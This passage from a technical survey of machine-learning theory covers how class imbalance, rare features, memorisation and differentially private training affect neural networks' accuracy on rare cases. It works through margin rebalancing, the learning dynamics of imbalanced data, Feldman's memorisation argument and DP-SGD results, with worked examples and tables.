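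The training scores follow the same two bell curves, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin sits exactly on it. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 15% of them rare, d = 4,000 and ‖μ‖ = 1.75, this happened to more than half of the rare class's scores. The two classes would look cleanly separated if we checked only the training scores.

The effect is worse for the rare class because both classes share one limit. The squared distance by which the classifier can move training scores, averaged over all examples, is at most (1 − ρ²)·d/n. Moving the few rare examples a long way adds little to this average, so the classifier gets the widest margin by moving them furthest.

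Lyu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on each of three real data sets and found the same cut-off bell curves in all three. The data sets were gene activity in single cells, CIFAR-10 images represented by features from a ResNet-18 network, and film reviews represented by features from the language model BERT. The rare class made up 20%, 10% and 2% of the training examples. These results are good evidence for the shape of the distortion, but the experiments did not test how the error scales with n_r or ‖μ‖.

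### What margin rebalancing changes

Margin rebalancing requires the nearest rare training example to stay τ times as far from the boundary as the nearest common one. A value of τ above 1 pushes the boundary away from the rare class. Lyu and colleagues prove that this changes only the intercept:

b(τ) = b(1) + κ·(τ − 1)/(τ + 1),

where κ is the margin of the ordinary classifier. The weights stay the same because the classifier still looks for the direction with the widest gap between the two classes. The value of τ only decides how to divide that gap. In the worked example, the gap runs from −153 to 1,100, and a τ of about 7 puts the boundary at zero.

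When n and d grow in proportion, the best τ grows roughly as √(1/p) for small p. This choice of τ sets b to zero and gives both classes the same error, Φ(−ρ‖μ‖). In simulations with 100 examples and d = 200, rebalancing made the two errors equal. Without rebalancing, the classifier's error on the rare class approached 100% as that class shrank, while its error on the common class approached zero.

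That shared error still rises as p falls, because the weights point less accurately along μ. Since n is fixed, a smaller share also means fewer rare examples, so this result cannot separate the effects of share and count. Rebalancing also leaves the classifier's confidence unreliable. In simulations with 1,000 examples, d = 500 and ‖μ‖ = 1, the predicted probabilities became more inflated as the rare class shrank, even with the best τ.

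### Three regimes and the count rule

To separate the number of rare examples from their share of the data, Lyu and colleagues let the imbalance grow with the dimension. In slightly changed notation, p shrinks as d^(−a), ‖μ‖² grows as d^s, and n grows as d^(1+c), with a, s and c positive. The number of rare examples is n_r = pn, so d/n_r = d^(a−c). Substituting this turns their conditions on the exponents into conditions on n_r, ‖μ‖ and d, again with σ = 1. Here ≪ means "much smaller than".

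| Condition on the exponents | Condition on n_r, ‖μ‖ and d | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| a − c < s | d ≪ n_r‖μ‖² | Both errors approach 0 without rebalancing |
| s < a − c < 2s | n_r‖μ‖² ≪ d ≪ n_r‖μ‖⁴ | The rare class's error approaches 1 without rebalancing, and both errors approach 0 with a suitable τ |
| a − c > 2s | n_r‖μ‖⁴ ≪ d | The average of the two errors is about 1/2 or more for every τ |

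Both thresholds follow from the class averages. If n_c is very large, only the averaged noise of the rare class matters, and the weights contain half of it. Before scaling, this noise shifts the boundary by about d/(4n_r), while a new rare example scores about ‖μ‖². The shift is harmless if n_r‖μ‖² is well above d. Once rebalancing has removed the shift, ‖μ‖² only has to exceed the random variation in the score. When noise dominates the weights, that variation is about √(d/(4n_r)), so n_r‖μ‖⁴ has to be well above d.

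For noise of scale σ, the condition on ‖μ‖⁴ has σ⁴d in place of d, so n_r‖μ‖⁴ has to exceed a constant times σ⁴d. Call this the count rule, because the number of rare examples matters but their share of the data does not. The same rule for a rare feature has μ_r in place of μ. For a rare class, meeting the count rule is enough only if the intercept is also corrected. Without that correction, the stricter condition on n_r‖μ‖² applies.

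Neither condition depends on the total n, so in this model a larger common class does no harm once the boundary is in the right place. A rough calculation for a rare feature in a ReLU network gives a different condition. If only n_r of the n examples carry the feature μ_r, its coefficient γ reaches about n_r‖μ_r‖²/(σ²d), while the noise memorised from all n examples still disturbs the response to a new input by about √(n/d). The feature outweighs this disturbance if

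(n_r²/n)‖μ_r‖⁴ > constant · σ⁴d.

Call this the count-and-share rule, since n_r²/n is the number of rare examples multiplied by their share. The two rules plausibly differ because of how each model fits common examples. A ReLU network that memorises all n examples separately carries noise from each of them, while the linear classifier relies on the common class's average, which becomes less noisy as the class grows.

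The averaging argument also gives approximate errors for the worked example with 5 rare and 95 common examples, although the theorem assumes that n is larger than d.

| ‖μ‖ | n_r‖μ‖²/d | n_r‖μ‖⁴/d | Rare-class error, ordinary boundary | Rare-class error, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.04 | practically 100% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.3 | practically 100% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5 | practically 100% | 0.003% |
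| 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 195 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Between signal strengths of about 5 and 22, nearly all of the rare class's error comes from the position of the boundary.

Lyu and colleagues observed all three regimes in a simulation with d = 2,000. Its settings imply about 4,300 training examples and a signal strength of about 2.7. Ignoring constants, the theoretical thresholds are about 200 and 20 rare examples, so rebalancing should matter most between them.

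Choosing τ also becomes harder as the signal weakens. In the middle regime, τ must be well above d/(n_r‖μ‖²) to restore accuracy on the rare class and well below √(d/n_r) to preserve accuracy on the common one. These limits meet when n_r‖μ‖⁴ = d, and below that point no τ works.

### Why the rare class can get worse at first

The max-margin results describe where training ends up. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, study how it gets there. They split the average loss into L_r, the part from the rare examples, and L_c, the part from the common ones. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −η(∇L_r + ∇L_c), where ∇ denotes the gradient. If the step is small, L_r changes by

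−η·∇L_r·(∇L_r + ∇L_c) = −η·‖∇L_r‖²·(1 + C·cos α).

Here C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's gradient, and α is the angle between the two. The rare class's loss falls only if

1 + C·cos α > 0.

If the gradients have equal length, C is 1 and the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, C is roughly n_c/n_r. With 60 common examples for every rare one, cos α has to be above −1/60, so even a slight conflict between the classes, with an angle above about 91 degrees, raises the rare class's loss.

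The intercept alone can create such a conflict. Suppose a network starts with an output of zero for every input, and at first changes only its intercept. With 95 common and five rare examples, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the common label a probability of 95% for every input. The loss on a common example then falls from 0.69 to 0.05, while the loss on a rare example rises from 0.69 to 3.0. The average falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so gradient descent makes this change despite the higher loss on rare examples.

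The conflict between the two classes later weakens because the model fits the common examples well, which shrinks their gradient. If the common class makes up 95% of the data, the two classes' gradients on the intercept cancel once the model gives every input a 95% probability of being common. After that, the model can improve only through weights that respond differently to rare and common inputs.

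Francazi and colleagues call this early deterioration the minority initial drop. In an experiment with 60 common examples for every rare one, the network labelled every common training example correctly and every rare one wrongly within the first epoch (one pass through the data).

One experiment compared ordinary gradient descent with a version that divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two. In the second version, the change in the rare class's loss is −η·‖∇L_r‖·(1 + cos α), which is negative unless the gradients are exactly opposite. This version avoided the drop, and after about 200 epochs it had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

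Normalisation works less well when a network trains on small random batches, as most do. Each batch contains few rare examples, so their average gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that would help the whole rare class. Dividing this average by its length corrects its size but not its direction. In the experiments, the drop returned with random batches and disappeared again when every batch contained equal numbers from both classes.

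The condition depends on C, not directly on the number of examples. A class that is harder to learn can have a different gradient length even if it has as many examples as the others. Class sizes predict C fairly well at the start of training but not later, so a correction based only on class sizes can become wrong as training continues.

### How long training follows the common class

Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the rare class to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio, because the common class's gradient must first shrink by about that factor. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the delay that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

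Bachoc and colleagues compare the solution that minimises the common group's loss alone with the one that minimises the full loss. If the rare group contributes little, the two solutions are close. The distance between them is at most 4s/k, where s is an upper bound on the size of the rare group's gradient and curvature, and k is the smallest curvature of the common group's loss near its solutions. Because the average loss divides by all n examples, s is roughly proportional to the rare group's share.

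They then consider a training path that leads first to the common-only solution and only afterwards to the full one. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the full solution, and Λ is the largest curvature of the full loss, the first stage takes a time of at least

(1/Λ) · log(k·D/(4s)).

Dividing this time by the learning rate gives the approximate number of steps. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε takes at least another (1/Λ)·log(1/ε).

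The example has a single weight x. The common loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the rare loss is r(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c. The factor r is small, and a smaller r means greater imbalance. Starting from x = −2c with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight reaches the common-only solution, x = 0, after about 525 steps for r = 0.01, 759 for r = 0.001 and 990 for r = 0.0001. Each tenfold increase in imbalance therefore adds about 230 steps. Covering 99% of the remaining distance to the minimum of the combined loss takes roughly another 450 steps, whatever the imbalance.

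The bound covers an unfavourable path, which Bachoc and colleagues call "unlucky". Most paths would pass near the common-only solution without reaching it exactly. The two predictions probably differ because of the shape of the loss. In the one-weight example, the common gradient shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the number of steps needed to reduce it by a given factor grows with the logarithm of that factor. With the logistic loss and separable data, gradients eventually shrink only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so reducing the common gradient by a factor of 60 takes about 60 times as long.

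Bachoc and colleagues also measured the delay in image classifiers. They kept all 5,000 training images in each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and reduced the tenth class to between 50 and 4,000. They counted the epochs until overall training accuracy reached 90%, then the extra epochs until accuracy on the rare class reached 90%. The table gives the extra epochs as a percentage of the first count.

| Network | Parameters | 50 rare images | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
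|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 50 rare images, ResNet-18's training accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. Reducing the class from 500 images to 50 less than doubled the relative delay, so the delay grew much more slowly than the imbalance ratio. Larger networks had shorter delays, possibly because they can memorise the rare examples more easily. These are training accuracies, so they do not show whether the networks learned features of the rare class.

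The delay depends on more than a group's share of the examples. In a set of satellite images, about 3% were bluish, and a ResNet-18 needed 45% more epochs to reach 90% training accuracy on them. In a census data set, high-income women also made up 3% of the examples, but a different type of network needed 416% more epochs. The difference between the networks may explain part of this gap, but bluish images are also probably much easier to recognise than high-income women. The women are a subgroup within the high-income label, so this case lies between a rare class and a rare feature.

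### When a larger share fails to help

In *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify a case in which increasing a small class or group's share of the data makes their bounds on the error worse.

The inputs come from several groups, each with its own normal distribution, and a group is a minority if its share of the inputs is below the average. The labels are separate from the groups, and the same hidden network determines them in every group. This network has one layer of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off for large positive and negative inputs. A second network of the same form is trained to recover the hidden network's weights.

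Memorisation plays no part here, unlike in the signal-plus-noise model, because the required number of examples n is proportional to d·log²d, and so larger than d, and because a special starting procedure places the weights close to the correct ones. The bound on each group's error is roughly proportional to √(d·log n/n) times a factor that depends on the groups' shares, means and covariances (how widely each group's inputs spread).

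Li and colleagues compare groups with equally large means while holding the total n fixed. Increasing the minority's share lowers the bounds on its own error and on the average error if the minority has the smallest spread, but raises both if it has the largest. Widely spread inputs often fall where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so they produce small gradients and provide little information about the weights. Replacing more informative majority examples with them therefore hurts both groups. Very concentrated inputs are also unhelpful because they cover too few directions.

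Simulations with two groups agreed with the bounds. When the minority's variance was a tenth of the majority's, raising the minority's share from 0 to 50% lowered both the minority's test loss and the average test loss. When the minority's variance was ten times the majority's, raising its share from 0 to 30% increased both losses.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in 5,000 photographs of celebrities and varied the shares of men and women. Increasing the minority's share had opposite effects depending on which sex was the minority. They attribute this to the groups' covariances, but those differed by only about 4% (5.18 for men and 4.97 for women). Other differences, such as how common blond hair is in each group, could also explain the result.

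The count rule does not predict this effect, because it implies that adding rare examples always helps. But the rule assumes that the new examples carry the same feature at the same strength, whereas Li and colleagues replace one kind of input with another of different quality.

### What more training can repair

More training can raise low training accuracy on the rare class, and normalising the gradients or balancing the batches can speed this up. But the network may fit the rare examples by memorising their noise, and in the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues, further training hardly changes the balance between learning the feature and memorising the noise.

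In Lyu and colleagues' setting, gradient descent converges to the max-margin boundary, so more training brings the classifier closer to the shifted position. Changing the intercept is enough to correct the shift and requires no new weights. A developer could check for this problem by comparing the scores of new rare and common examples. If the rare examples mostly score higher than the common ones but still fall on the wrong side of zero, the boundary is in the wrong place.

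If the scores of the two classes largely overlap, no intercept will separate them. In the worked example, with five rare examples and ‖μ‖ = 3, rebalancing still leaves an error of about 35%. Increasing the number of rare examples to 50, with the 95 common ones unchanged, would reduce the error to about 16%. Keeping the original five and doubling the signal strength to 6 would reduce it to about 6%.

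## Correct predictions without learning the feature: memorised examples and private training

The thresholds so far assume that the noise in one example doesn't help label any other. Real photographs often violate this assumption. If most of the lions in a training set stand in dry grass, a network that memorises their backgrounds may label a new side-on lion correctly because of the grass, without having learned the side view.

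### Why a single example can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often has to memorise individual labels to get close to the lowest possible error. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Their frequencies are long-tailed, meaning rare subpopulations together make up a substantial part of the data. The learner does not know the frequencies in advance and may not predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

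In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, memorising its label gains almost nothing. If its frequency is around 1/n, getting the label right lowers the error by about 1/n. The learner cannot tell these cases apart from a single example, so it does best by memorising the label in both.

Feldman measures memorisation by leaving examples out. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a network trained on the full set labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. The main theorem, simplified to examples whose subpopulation appears once, is

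error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of these examples that the learner gets wrong),

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that it appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With ten balanced classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

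That calculation assumes the same inputs recur. For images, which never recur exactly, Feldman adds a condition called coupling, which requires the prediction on a training example to be correlated with the predictions on other examples from its subpopulation. Feldman shows that linear classifiers in high dimension meet this condition if the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated, and considers it likely that deep networks meet it too.

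Coupling can fail in the signal-plus-noise model. In the worked example, n = 100, d = 10,000 and σ = 1. If only one training example carries a rare feature of length 10, the response to μ_r is just ‖μ_r‖²/(σ²d) = 0.01 when that example's noise coefficient reaches 1. The noise memorised from all 100 examples disturbs the response to a new input by about √(n/d) = 0.1. The network labels the training example correctly but mislabels about 46% of new examples with the feature. With a feature of length 50, the response is 0.25 and the error rate on new examples with the feature is 0.6%.

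Feldman's score counts an example as memorised whether the network learned a feature from that one example or fitted its noise, because in either case the network could not have labelled it reliably without training on it. Feldman's theorem gives a reason to fit rare examples, but it does not show that memorised noise is useful.

### Evidence from leaving images out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

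In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set. The memorised images therefore contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

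Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which one memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had such an effect. The images in a pair usually looked alike, which suggests that the network had learned something they visibly shared and not just noise. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* calls it unclear how far the theoretical arguments for memorisation extend to typical data sets.

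### Noise with a pattern for each class

Xu and Chen add useful memorisation to the theory of gradient descent by giving each class its own kind of noise. In their model, an example of class k contains a feature u_k in one patch and noise A_kζ in the other. The vector ζ has d independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1. The matrix A_k stretches and mixes these entries, so the noise varies in a different pattern for each class. For instance, backgrounds in lion photographs might vary mainly in the colour of the grass, and those in dog photographs mainly in the furniture.

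The inner product of a noise vector from class k with one from class j averages zero, and its typical size is ‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F. This is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Let n_k be the number of training examples in class k. A neuron that has memorised their noise responds to new noise of the same class with a typical size proportional to √n_k·‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F. The factor is √n_k and not n_k because the individual contributions have random signs. A neuron that has memorised the noise of class j responds to the same input with a typical size proportional to √n_j·‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F. Dividing the two and squaring gives the noise correlation ratio:

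Γ_{k,j} = n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²).

These responses can be positive or negative, but ReLU passes on only the positive ones. In a wide network, some neurons of every class respond positively, so the class with the stronger responses gets the larger output. A linear classifier could not use this information, because a noise vector and its negative are equally likely and would push its output in opposite directions.

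Statement 2(b) of Xu and Chen's main theorem turns this into a bound. If Γ_{k,j} is above a constant for every other class j, the error on certain test examples of class k is at most

Σ exp(−c·L²·Γ_{k,j}),

where the sum runs over the other classes, c is a positive constant and L describes which test examples the bound covers. The strength of u_k does not appear. A separate part of the theorem covers success through the feature itself, and Xu and Chen prove harmful overfitting only when both the feature and the noise pattern are too weak.

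If all classes have the same noise, as in the standard model, Γ_{k,j} reduces to n_k/n_j. For a class of five examples and another of 95, this is about 0.05. The rare class's pattern would have to be 19 times as distinctive, measured by the squared norms, to raise Γ_{k,j} to 1. Xu and Chen infer that enlarging a common class can reduce accuracy on a rare one, although their result shows only that the upper bound on the rare class's error rises.

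A rare feature probably has an advantage if it belongs to a large class. If the five side-on lions stand in the same grass as the other 45, all 50 help the network to memorise the pattern. The theorem does not cover this case, because each class in it has only one feature.

### Which test examples the bound covers

Statement 2(b) applies only to test examples that Xu and Chen call L-long-tailed. Whether an example of class k qualifies depends on the class-k neurons that respond positively to its noise. The sum of their weight vectors must have an inner product with the noise that is at least of order L times the typical size of such an inner product for class-k noise. If these inner products were distributed like the absolute value of a normal random variable, about a third of the examples would qualify at L = 1 and about 5% at L = 2.

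A side-on lion in front of an unusual background would therefore probably not meet the definition, even though it has a rare feature. The correct class's neurons also already respond strongly to the examples that do meet it, so a low error on them is less surprising.

### Simulated noise and unusual images

Xu and Chen tested their theory on synthetic data with five classes, 100 training examples per class and d = 1,000. They varied the feature strength from 0.001 to 3.8 and the noise correlation ratio from 1 to 1,400. Test accuracy rose with both quantities. At high ratios, accuracy was nearly optimal even when the feature strength was close to zero.

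They then reduced the feature strength to 0.000001 and varied the number of examples per class from 10 to 200. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of examples. This fits Statement 2(b), because n_k and n_j cancel when the classes are the same size.

The simulations varied the strength of the noise along one direction and kept its standard deviation along the others at 0.5. If each class has its own special direction, a ratio of 1,400 requires a standard deviation of about 28 along it. The noise component in that direction is then typically much longer than the strongest feature in the experiment. The theorem also assumes that the pattern is spread over several directions, so these simulations test the idea outside the conditions of the proof.

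Xu and Chen scored each real training image by how much it increased the squared Frobenius norm of its class's covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together. High-scoring images included scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects. Xu and Chen removed increasing fractions of the highest- or lowest-scoring images, then trained LeNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones.

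This agrees with the theory but also has a simpler explanation. Unusual images contain shapes that the other images lack, so removing them also removes rare features. The covariance of whole images cannot separate the two explanations, because it includes variation in both the object and the background.

### Recombining features seen only once

Memorised examples could also help with inputs that resemble no single training example. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies this in a linear model. Each input has d features, each of which is independently 0, +1 or −1. Common features are often nonzero, while rare ones may be nonzero in only one training example or none. The label is a weighted sum of the features, possibly with noise. When there are far more features than examples, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the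 shortest weight vector that minimises the training loss.

The proof relies on the fact that most training examples contain at most one rare feature. Examples with no rare features determine the weights of the common features. Subtracting the common features' contribution from the label of an example with one rare feature then gives that feature's weight. For example, if an input contains two common features with known weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and one rare feature, all with the value +1, and its label is 1.5, the rare feature's weight must be 0.7. Without label noise, the network recovers most of the rare features in the training set exactly, including many that appear only once. It can then predict the label of an input that combines several of them, even if no training example did. With label noise of variance σ², each rare feature seen once adds an error of order σ², up to a logarithmic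 factor.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that add up the labels of three small pictures. The training data included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each of which appeared only once. Every test input contained two of these characters. In the table, three of the networks process each picture separately and then combine the results, while the cross-channel network mixes the pictures starting in the first layer. Zhou and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, to prevent full memorisation.

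| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear combination | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer combination | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Cross-channel | 23.0 | 23.7 |

Weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but greatly increased the test loss of the three networks that could recombine pictures. Weight decay affects more than memorisation, so it may have harmed these networks in other ways. The cross-channel network failed with or without weight decay, so memorising the characters is not enough if the architecture cannot combine them.

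The test inputs reused the Omniglot images from the training set, so they show that a network can recombine pictures it has memorised, but not that it can recognise a new drawing of a character it has seen once. The linear model is also limited because its noise is in the labels, not the inputs, so there is no noise patch to memorise in place of the rare feature. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorisation can harm composition if a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with an unrelated one.

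### Penalising memorisation directly

If rare cases depend on memorisation, suppressing memorisation should reduce accuracy on them most. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by giving every training image a fixed, random second label. An extra output layer learns to predict this label from the rest of the network's features, which is possible only if those features contain information about individual images. A penalty trains the rest of the network to make this prediction fail.

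Without the penalty, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet. The best penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to undersampling. They also found that part of the drop comes from near-copies of training images in the test set, which memorisation helps the network classify.

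They then used ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images while the test set is unchanged. With a strong penalty, the network did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy.

This is good evidence that rare classes depend on information specific to a few images, but that information isn't necessarily noise. If five images share a rare feature, an output layer that detects only this feature can narrow the random label down to about five candidates, so it will be right about 20% of the time. A feature shared by 1,000 images would give a success rate of only about 0.1%. The penalty therefore discourages rare features as well as memorised noise.

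The figure of 80 images may not apply generally, because the penalty in this experiment was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet, and a weaker penalty might have spared smaller classes. The method also measures something different from Feldman's score; the correlation between the two on CIFAR-100 was only 0.08. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer alone, some memorisation moved to earlier layers.

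### How private training limits memorisation

Differential privacy guarantees that no single training example changes the outcome of training very much. If two data sets differ in one example, the probability of any outcome when training on one is at most e^ε times its probability when training on the other, plus a very small constant. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. Feldman notes that a small ε prevents a network from memorising individual labels, and cites private networks that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 92.8%.

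The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It computes a separate gradient for each example and clips any gradient longer than C to length C. It then averages the gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_n to every coordinate. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

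Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse DP-SGD on a model in which each class has a common and a rare feature. The main quantity in their results follows from comparing two effects of a training step. Suppose a share p of all examples carries a feature u. The length of an example's gradient is roughly proportional to ‖u‖ + σ√d, so clipping reduces it by a factor of about

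Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ√d).

Each step then raises the network's response to u by an amount proportional to p·Λ·‖u‖². The privacy noise changes the same response by a random amount of typical size σ_n‖u‖. Dividing the two gives

p·Λ·‖u‖/σ_n.

Xu and Chen prove an upper bound on the group's test loss that includes a term proportional to 1/(p·Λ·‖u‖/σ_n), where ‖u‖/σ_n is the feature-to-noise ratio. The group's share and its feature-to-noise ratio multiply each other in this term, so a feature with half the share needs about twice the strength to compensate. The lower bound also increases as the share or the ratio falls, but it contains the square of the ratio, so the two bounds do not determine the exact dependence.

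Share matters here only if the privacy noise stays fixed. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, use a standard result by which σ_n is proportional to C√T/(nε) for T training steps. Substituting this and p = n_r/n gives

p·Λ·‖u‖/σ_n ∝ n_r·ε·Λ·‖u‖/(C√T).

The total n cancels, so for a fixed privacy budget and number of steps, this part of the loss depends on the number of rare examples, not their share. Another term in the upper bound is proportional to 1/(Λp√n). Since p√n equals √(n_r²/n), this term combines count and share in the same way as the count-and-share rule.

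### Experiments with private training

Xu and Chen trained a small network on 450 synthetic examples with d = 100 and σ = 0.2. The table's last column gives the product from the derivation above, with C and σ_n set to 1.

| Group | Feature strength | Share | Share × strength | Share × strength × clipping factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | 1.76 | 0.29 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
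| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

As the privacy noise increased, test loss generally rose and the gaps between groups widened. Groups with stronger features had lower losses. The two groups with a share of 22% differ only in feature strength, so comparing them isolates the effect of strength. The experiment is weaker evidence for the role of share because no two groups differ only in share.

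They also trained private networks with ε = 3 on images shrunk inside a border, treating the object as the feature and the border as noise. As the border grew from 0% to 75% of the image, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. However, shrinking an object also removes detail, which could lower accuracy even without privacy noise.

Zhang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to the class-specific noise of Xu and Chen's 2025 paper. In their bounds, privacy noise interferes with learning a feature u_k in proportion to ‖u_k‖·√(2·log(2/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. It interferes with memorising a noise pattern in proportion to √(d + L²)·‖A_k‖_op, where ‖A_k‖_op is the largest standard deviation of the noise in any direction. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.05, L = 1 and ‖u_k‖ = ‖A_k‖_op = 1, these factors are about 2.7 and 32. The difference is plausible because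 a feature occupies one direction, while a noise pattern can extend over many, and privacy noise enters along all of them. But both factors come from upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that the actual errors differ in this way.

In the paper's simulations with a feature strength of 0.5 and strongly class-specific noise, an ordinary network responded about equally to the feature and to its training noise. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 responded much less to the noise than to the feature, and its response to the noise was sometimes negative. Private networks reached nearly optimal accuracy when the feature was strong, but did much worse when it was weak, even with a high noise correlation ratio.

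On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked the test images with the same covariance score as Xu and Chen. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones.

These losses must come mainly from how clipping and added noise affect training, because the privacy guarantee alone is too weak to explain them. If a network trained without a certain image labels it correctly 10% of the time, a guarantee with ε = 3 still allows a network trained with the image to label it correctly about 95% of the time, and ε = 8 allows even more. Clipping and added noise also slow the learning of rare features, so private training cannot show whether the lost accuracy came from memorised noise.

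### Whether shared noise is just another feature

A natural objection to the class-specific model is that a pattern shared by a whole class is not really noise. Xu and Chen themselves call what the network learns from it "implicit features". If grass appears behind most lions and few dogs, it helps determine the label and so fits the usual definition of a feature.

The mathematics supports this objection when the pattern lies along a single direction. Let the noise of each class have standard deviation λ along a direction of its own and σ along all others. As long as λ is much smaller than σ√d, and the classes are equally large, the noise correlation ratio is about

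Γ ≈ 1 + λ⁴/(σ⁴d).

The last term is λ⁴/(σ⁴d), which is the ReLU expression n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) with λ in place of ‖μ‖ and without the factor n. In the worked example, this term reaches 1 at λ = 10, while the ReLU expression reaches 1 at a signal strength of 3.2 for a feature that all 100 examples carry. This kind of noise pattern behaves much like a feature that varies in strength and appears with a random sign.

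The objection is weaker when the pattern is spread over many directions. No single vector then separates the classes, but many small differences in variation can still add up to a reliable response. It is reasonable to call such a pattern a feature, but the earlier thresholds would not apply because it is not a fixed vector μ with a single length.

In either case, the network has learned something other than μ_r. The thresholds for a rare feature still describe when the network can use that feature on inputs where nothing else is informative. When something else is informative, a network well below the threshold for the side view can still label most new side-on lions correctly. A developer could check for this by testing the network on side-on lions in front of backgrounds that are equally common for dogs and lions.

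## Training changes that help a rare feature: augmentation, Mixup, reweighting and synthetic data

When a network fails to learn a rare feature, a remedy can change the number of rare examples, the strength of the feature, the noise the network memorises or the speed of learning. The direct way to increase the number of rare examples is to collect more of them. Active learning does this selectively, by choosing which examples people should label.

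Repeating the rare examples already in a training set helps less. Ten copies of a photograph of a side-on lion also contain ten copies of its background, so the rare feature's coefficient and the photograph's noise coefficient both grow ten times as fast, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### Augmentation that turns common features into rare ones

Data augmentation adds altered versions of the training examples, such as mirrored or shifted photographs. Shen and colleagues analyse alterations that turn one feature into another. If most cows in a training set face right, adding a mirror image of every photograph gives equal numbers of cows facing each way.

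Their neurons raise small inputs to a power q of at least 3, much like the steep activations of Cao and colleagues. Each example carries one of K features of equal length. Apart from shared factors, the network learns a feature with share p after a time of about 1/(p‖μ_r‖^q), and memorises the noise of a single example after about n/(σ√d)^q. It therefore memorises the examples of any feature whose share is well below

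1/(n·SNR^q),

where the SNR is that of the rare feature. Multiplying by n turns this into a cutoff on the number of rare examples, 1/SNR^q. The total n cancels, so only the count matters, as in the count rule, although the strength enters with a different power.

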